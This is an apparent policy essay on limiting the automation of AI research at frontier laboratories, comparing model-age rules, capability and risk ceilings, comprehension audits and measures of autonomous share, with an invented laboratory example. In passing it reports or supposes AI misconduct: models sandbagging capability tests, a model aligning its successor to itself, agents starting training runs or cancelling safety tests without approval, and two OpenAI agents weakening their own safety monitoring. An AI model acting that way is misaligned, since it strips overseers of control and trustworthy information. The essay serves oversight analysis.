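In early December 2026, a nine-month rule would have restricted laboratories to models finished by early March. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development in February and 26 percent in August, so the rule might have reversed much of that rise. But some of the rise may have come from staff learning to use agents better, and the rule wouldn't have reversed that part.

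The shorter waits would delay AI progress much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

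The delays are short because a laboratory can keep working with its previous model, which is only slightly behind. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude. If all research stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. The 37 days in Gould and Bostock's estimate are less than half of that.

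Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. The proposed legal wait covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of modest upgrades and argue that none was significant.

### A ceiling on capability

Age is only a stand-in for what a model can do. The AI Futures Project also considers limiting research to models below a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though it calls this more complicated. Like the age rule, this limit needs no total and no measure of autonomy, but a test score is harder to establish than a training date. Auditors would have to test every model used in research, including those the company never releases. To catch models trained to do badly on the tests, the group suggests having AI auditors review all of a company's research.

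Even if companies don't manipulate a test score, it may not measure the ability that matters. A ceiling two points above Mythos 5's score would have allowed the unreleased Anthropic model that Mowshowitz describes, although that model was much better than Mythos 5 at substituting for the company's researchers. A regulator could cap scores on research tests instead, but companies would then have more reason to hide their models' research skills.

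Officials also have to decide whether to raise the ceiling over time. If it stays constant, the models that do research fall further and further behind the newest ones. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could keep a constant ceiling only if it was fairly high, presumably because foreign competitors wouldn't be bound by it. If the ceiling rises, officials have to decide how quickly, whereas an age rule adjusts automatically.

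Neither rule limits the number of agents. A laboratory could run ten times as many copies of a permitted model, or give them better tools. Unlike a ceiling, a limit on compute would cover the extra copies.

In a passage that Reece quotes, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call instead for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The limits would restrict the models that companies build, not the ones they use for research, so a company could automate all of its research as long as the resulting models stayed below the limit. Reece thinks Amodei is more concerned about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned about how far it goes.

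### Audits of human understanding

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which set no limit on the models or the amount of automation. Independent experts ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it, and work on it stops if they can't. The audits address a weakness of counting approvals. In the open-source review data, approvals hardly changed while human comments per line fell by half.

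The auditors would spend a long time inside the company, learning its systems and following its experiments, code changes and upcoming releases. They would pick a "contribution" from this work, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment with its conclusions. One contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much an agent did.

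The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes on notice too short for cramming. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work but not to produce answers. At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behavior and the process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

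In one of the paper's two fictional examples, agents had written most of a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best one to other teams. Human reviewers had approved every change. The team explained the design well, but when an auditor asked about runs that stop early, the team lead said the program excluded them. In fact, it filled in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could choose a broken run as the best. Nobody in the room knew whether this had happened, and the team failed the audit.

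In the other example, an engineer couldn't say why a benchmark result had jumped by six points, but knew the possible causes, had recorded the problem as unresolved and could explain why the team had put off investigating it. The engineer's argument that the problem was harmless had a flaw. The team still passed, with advice to analyze errors more carefully. The audit grades whether people understand their work, which is narrower than whether the work is good.

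A team whose gaps are in less critical areas gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing them. If a team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything, and the company may have to roll back earlier releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. A missed meeting counts as a failure until the meeting takes place.

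No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits at one laboratory, without binding consequences. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail and the auditors pick n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 10 percent and n is 22, the chance that every audit passes is 0.9^22, or about 9.8 percent, so the chance of finding at least one failure is about 90 percent. With 21 audits, it would be 89 percent. If only 5 percent of contributions would fail, the chance with 22 audits would drop to 68 percent, and the laboratory would need 45 audits to reach 90 percent.

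A sample of audits that is likely to find one failure can still miss most of them. If a laboratory makes 1,000 contributions and 100 of them would fail, 22 random audits will find about two. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognize only seven in ten, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 80 percent. Even if all 22 audits pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 13 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range.

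The pilot would take two full-time auditors about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate around 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, including 132 hours in meetings (22 meetings × 1.5 hours × 4 people). That is a small amount of work for a frontier company. They would consider the grading reliable if two auditors, scoring separately, agreed at least 90 percent of the time. But they concede that if the pilot found no failures, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits didn't work.

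An audit doesn't require measuring a total or separating human from autonomous work. But it depends on expert judgment of what people understand, and on auditors whose income or access may depend on the few companies they examine. It limits speed only indirectly, by discouraging a team from accepting more work than it can absorb. A team that let agents do everything could pass every audit if its members studied the results closely.

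### A ceiling on risk

Limits on age, capability and understanding are all meant to prevent harm, so the AI Futures Project considers limiting the risk of harm directly, with a rule such as "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the limit.

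The 1 percent comes from an example. The group supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to get from automating all coding to outclassing top experts at almost everything, and that this would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could reduce the chance to about 40 percent. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and if r is the monthly risk from each, then

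(1 − r)^54 = 0.60

which gives r ≈ 0.94 percent. But regulation is supposed to make the transition slower. If it added the year that the group thinks the US could take before China caught up, there would be 90 company-months, and a risk of 1 percent in each would add up to about 60 percent. To stay at 40 percent, the ceiling would have to be below 0.6 percent.

The group calls its ceiling enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

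In principle, a risk ceiling needs no share, training date or capability score, and a company gets credit under it for anything that makes the company safer. For example, the company could use a less efficient but safer algorithm. It could also withdraw a model that it caught trying to align the next model to itself, whereas slowing down alone would leave that model in place.

In practice the rule depends on numbers that nobody can check. Suppose five assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 4 percent. The average is 1.3 percent and the company is in breach, but without the last assessor the average would be 0.6 percent. A year without a catastrophe wouldn't show who is right, because the chance of one is 89 percent if the true risk is 1 percent a month and still 69 percent if it is 3 percent. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as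 a takeover. It could be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, or much later, when it is too late for governments to act.

METR's existing risk report gives no numerical estimate of this kind. Westover also objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under pressure to keep going, assessors might end up approving whatever the companies were doing.

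### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

Any of these rules could measure the wrong thing. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. (Bodkin and colleagues give a count of 14, which comes from a chart in the same study that sorts the answers differently.) But the researchers disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

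A forecasting researcher objected that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it tracks the danger. The objection applies to lines set at nine months or at a score on an index. A risk ceiling avoids the problem by naming the danger itself, but nobody can measure that danger. Comprehension audits fall between these two kinds of limit.

Others doubted that anyone could enforce a line. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Timing was also a problem, because a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. One former frontier researcher compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is close to the best argument for the age rule, since a date is a crude measure but hard to dispute.

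Almost all of the researchers favored transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. The sample isn't representative, though. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and referrals. They were also talking about AI systems that could handle software tasks of an hour or two.

### The case for keeping a share

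Shares do best on transparency, because they can show how far automation has gone while a company is still well within any limit. An inspector checking only the age of models would have had no reason to record the rise in work led by Claude. Audits could also produce a trend, but it would be noisy. If the failure rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, 22 audits would on average find about two failures instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

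A regulator can also tighten a share in small steps. Larsen and Dean illustrate their compute proposal with a slider, and one setting reduces capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute. This advantage is limited because a regulator can tighten an age rule gradually too. Nine months can become ten, and the agency in Amodei's proposal could lengthen the wait. But changing the wait only changes which models may help. The rule still bars the newest model from every kind of capabilities research, from tidying up a data file to choosing the next training run. Amodei points out, in a passage that Lifland quotes, that companies have for years used AI for mundane improvements, such as making calculations on their chips more efficient. A share with good weights could let that work continue and restrict the rest.

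The age rule also has one of the hardest problems of a share, because somebody still has to decide what counts as AI research. Suppose the newest model rewrites a program so that chips run faster. The company may want this to serve customers more cheaply, but the change may also speed up its training runs. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such decisions with practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would give them up if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

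A wrong decision could do more harm under the age rule than under a cap on a share. If a company passes off a capabilities project as safety research, the measured share of compute is off by the size of that project. Under an age rule with an exception for safety, the company's best model could work on the project without any limit. But auditors enforcing an age rule only have to decide whether a use is AI research, while under a cap on the autonomous share they would also have to judge how autonomous the work was and how much of it there was. A government could use an age rule as the binding limit and also require companies to publish their autonomous shares, which would help it judge whether nine months was long enough.

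## One month at one laboratory, counted each way

If a government required companies to publish the share of their research that is autonomous, a laboratory could truthfully report 5 percent or 80 percent for the same month, depending on what it counted. The laboratory in this example and its figures are invented, except for the ratio of 3.1 hours of agent running time to every hour that people work, which OpenAI reported for mid-August 2026.

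The laboratory has 1,000 researchers, who work 160,000 hours in the month, while its agents run for 496,000 hours. The agents complete 40,000 tasks on their own, each of which would have taken a skilled person two hours. The researchers complete 10,000 tasks, which take 16 hours each. These tasks fill all 160,000 of the researchers' hours, so that total already includes any time they spend checking the agents' work.

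The laboratory uses 100 units of research compute. The main training run, which people approved, takes 60. Experiments that people launched take 20, experiments that agents launched without approval take 12, and running the agents takes 8. The laboratory also makes 200 consequential decisions. Agents make 10 of these alone, and in another 110, people adopt an AI recommendation unchanged.

| Basis | Calculation | Autonomous share | Under a 50% cap |
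|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40,000 ÷ 50,000 | 80% | In breach |
| Running time | 496,000 ÷ 656,000 | 76% | In breach |
| Human-time equivalent | 80,000 ÷ 240,000 | 33% | Within the cap |
| Agent inference | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% | Within the cap |
| Agent-launched experiments, with the main run in the total | 12 ÷ 92 | 13% | Within the cap |
| Agent-launched experiments, without the main run | 12 ÷ 32 | 37.5% | Within the cap |
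| All agent compute (launched experiments plus inference) | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% | Within the cap |
| Decisions agents make alone | 10 ÷ 200 | 5% | Within the cap |
| Those decisions plus recommendations adopted unchanged | 120 ÷ 200 | 60% | In breach |

The cap would be severe by some of these counts and very loose by others. If it applied to tasks and people did no more tasks than before, agents would have to drop from 40,000 tasks to 10,000. The lost work would take people 60,000 hours, a month's work for 375 researchers. If it applied to running time, the laboratory would have to switch its agents off for about two-thirds of the hours they now run. But if it applied to decisions, agents could make 100 of the 200 alone, ten times as many as they do now.

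The first and third rows cover the same work but differ because the agents' tasks are only an eighth as long as the people's. According to The Rundown AI, the index behind Anthropic's report that Claude led 26 percent of its research weights tasks by human working time, so the 26 percent is closer in kind to the table's 33 percent than to its 80 percent. A regulator who compared it with another company's plain count of tasks could badly misjudge which company was more automated.

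The 33 percent is also the least certain figure here. The example assumes that an hour of agent running time yields about ten minutes' worth of human work, which is not a finding about OpenAI. If the estimated human time for the agents' tasks were off by a factor of 2.3, the possible error that ErnestScribbler found in METR's time horizons, the share could be anywhere from 18 to 53 percent, and the laboratory might be in breach after all.

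The share for decisions could be anywhere from 5 to 60 percent, depending on how many human approvals were only nominal. If auditors concluded that people had properly examined half of the 110 recommendations they adopted, the share would be 32.5 percent.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each row below changes only one thing about the original month. The third row assumes the faster agents use the same amount of compute.

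| Change | Tasks | Running time | Human-time equivalent | All agent compute | Decisions agents make alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 76% | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| The company splits people's tasks into one-hour pieces | 20% | 76% | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| Agents do the same work twice as fast | 80% | 61% | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| People approve a second training run of 100 units | 80% | 76% | 33% | 10% | 5% |
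| The company logs 200 more routine human approvals | 80% | 76% | 33% | 20% | 2.5% |
| An agent, not a person, starts the main run | 80% | 76% | 33% | 80% | 5.5% |

Splitting tasks is enough to bring the task share under the cap. The extra approvals would also bring the broader count of decisions under it, from 60 to 30 percent. Faster agents lower the running-time share, but not below 50 percent, which would require them to do the same work at least 3.1 times as fast. A company that made the first four changes together would exceed the cap only on running time, although its agents would do as much research as before and finish it sooner.

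The human-time equivalent is the same in every row to the nearest percent. That is an advantage over a plain count of tasks, provided that someone the company can't influence estimates the human time. But the human-time equivalent also doesn't change when an agent takes over the laboratory's largest decision.

A company could also go from compliance to breach without changing its records, because agent use is growing fast. Emberson bases the estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* on what the agents' work would cost at API prices. That pace fits The Rundown AI's figure for October, when the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of inference a day, about four times as much as in mid-August.

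Suppose agent inference in the invented laboratory doubled every month while its other compute stayed the same. The agent inference share would rise from 8 percent to 15, 26, 41 and 58 percent over the next four months. A company that looked far below the cap at one annual inspection could exceed it well before the next. But compute may grow more slowly than spending if researchers are also switching to more expensive models.

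Running time at OpenAI less than doubled over the same period, so two regulators using different measures could disagree about how fast the company was automating its research as well as how much it had already automated.

### When an agent starts the main run

In the last row, the amount of work stays the same, and the only change is that an agent decides to start the main training run without anyone's approval. Agents now make 11 of the 200 decisions alone. If starting the run counts as a task, they complete 40,001 of the 50,000 tasks, which still rounds to 80 percent. But the agents' share of compute rises from 20 to 80 percent, because an agent committed the run's 60 units.

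If the concern is human control, this is by far the most serious of the five changes, yet most of the counts barely change. Under a cap on decisions, the laboratory could still let agents make another 89 decisions on their own. Under a cap on tasks or running time, it would already have been in breach, and letting an agent start the run would not make the breach worse.

Besides the agent compute share, only one count from the first table changes much. The share of experiment compute that agents launched rises from 13 to 78 percent if the total includes the main run, but stays at 37.5 percent if it doesn't. Excluding the main run makes the agents' experiments easier to see, but would miss an agent starting the largest run of the year. It would be safer to calculate both shares and limit each.

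Even the counts that change could change too late. Chan and colleagues describe many of their metrics as lagging indicators, which measure automation that has already occurred. A monthly report would show the jump to 80 percent only after the run had begun, and perhaps after it had ended. The software that schedules jobs on the laboratory's chips could enforce the limit earlier by blocking any job that would put the agents over it.

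### Weighting decisions by the compute they commit

The example suggests a way to combine the two bases. Instead of counting every decision as one, a regulator could weight it by the compute it commits:

weighted decision share = compute committed by decisions agents make without human approval ÷ compute committed by all decisions

For training runs and experiments, this count gives 12 ÷ 92, or 13 percent, in the original month and 72 ÷ 92, or 78 percent, when an agent starts the main run. The results match those for agent-launched experiments because the two counts are identical for launches.

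The 8 units of agent inference are harder to classify. If people start the agents, people committed that compute. But who starts them may be changing. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describing a stage of adoption at which Claude starts most of the agents itself. He says Anthropic is one step short of that stage and "pushing toward" it. Once agents start most other agents, it makes sense to count most of the inference as committed by agents.

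Weighting removes some of the loopholes in a plain count. The 200 routine approvals would have no effect if they committed no compute. Dividing the main run into 60 stages of one unit each would leave its weight at 60. The regulator also wouldn't need to list which runs are large enough to be consequential, because a small run would count for very little.

A company could still lower its share by training more. Adding the second approved run to the total would reduce the weighted share in the original month from 13 to 6 percent. A run costs far more than filling in approval forms, but the company might want it anyway. An absolute limit would avoid the problem. For example, agents might be allowed to commit up to 10 units a month without approval, and no more than one at a time. People at the invented laboratory would then have to approve at least 2 of the 12 units that agents now commit to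 experiments, and no agent could start the main run, however much else the company trained.

Several decisions can also commit the same compute. Suppose an agent divides the month's compute among the teams, and people then approve every run. If the regulator looks only at who approved the runs, the weighted share is zero, even though an agent decided which teams could run large experiments. The regulator could instead count a unit of compute as autonomous if an agent alone made any of the decisions that committed it. Each unit would still be counted only once.

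### Where compute is a poor weight

The main trouble with this weighting is that a small experiment can matter more than a large one. Suppose an agent runs a test that uses 0.05 units and discovers a change that makes training 30 percent more efficient. The next 60-unit run then achieves what would otherwise have taken 78 units. That gain of 18 units is 360 times what the test used, but the test would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the weighted share.

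This may already be happening. The Rundown AI reports that people interviewed at OpenAI credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. The article doesn't give the amount of compute those insights took. Even if they came from large experiments, their value to the company probably depended little on the chip-hours used.

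A regulator would struggle to weight decisions by their results, because nobody knows the results when an agent launches the experiment, and a small test can understate them. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large.

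Requiring people to approve large training runs would partly address this. An insight about training changes a frontier model only when somebody uses it in a large run, and the decision to start that run has a large weight. The approvers can ask what is new in the run and where the idea came from, but this works only if they understand the change. Approval doesn't help with discoveries that never need a large run, such as a better way for agents to divide up their work, which could speed up research the same day.

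A routine decision can also look momentous when it is judged by the compute it commits. If a machine fails and an agent restarts the 60-unit run from a saved copy, the agent has in a sense committed whatever compute the run still needs, but nobody would call that taking control of the laboratory. A regulator could let the original approval carry over as long as the agent hadn't changed the data, the code or the planned length of the run. Inspectors would then have to check that none of these had changed.

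The weight also doesn't depend on how good the agents' decisions are. Chan and colleagues point out that agents much more reliable than people could need less oversight, even when they take high-stakes actions. Under compute weighting, a laboratory that had tested its agents on hundreds of past launches would get the same share as one that had never tested its agents.

Some of the most dangerous decisions commit almost no research compute. Releasing a model to customers uses external inference, which isn't in the total. An agent that cancels a safety test frees compute, so a literal calculation would give its decision a negative weight. The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own safety monitoring would have added almost nothing to a weighted share. For decisions like these, a regulator would need a separate list of actions that require human approval regardless of compute use.
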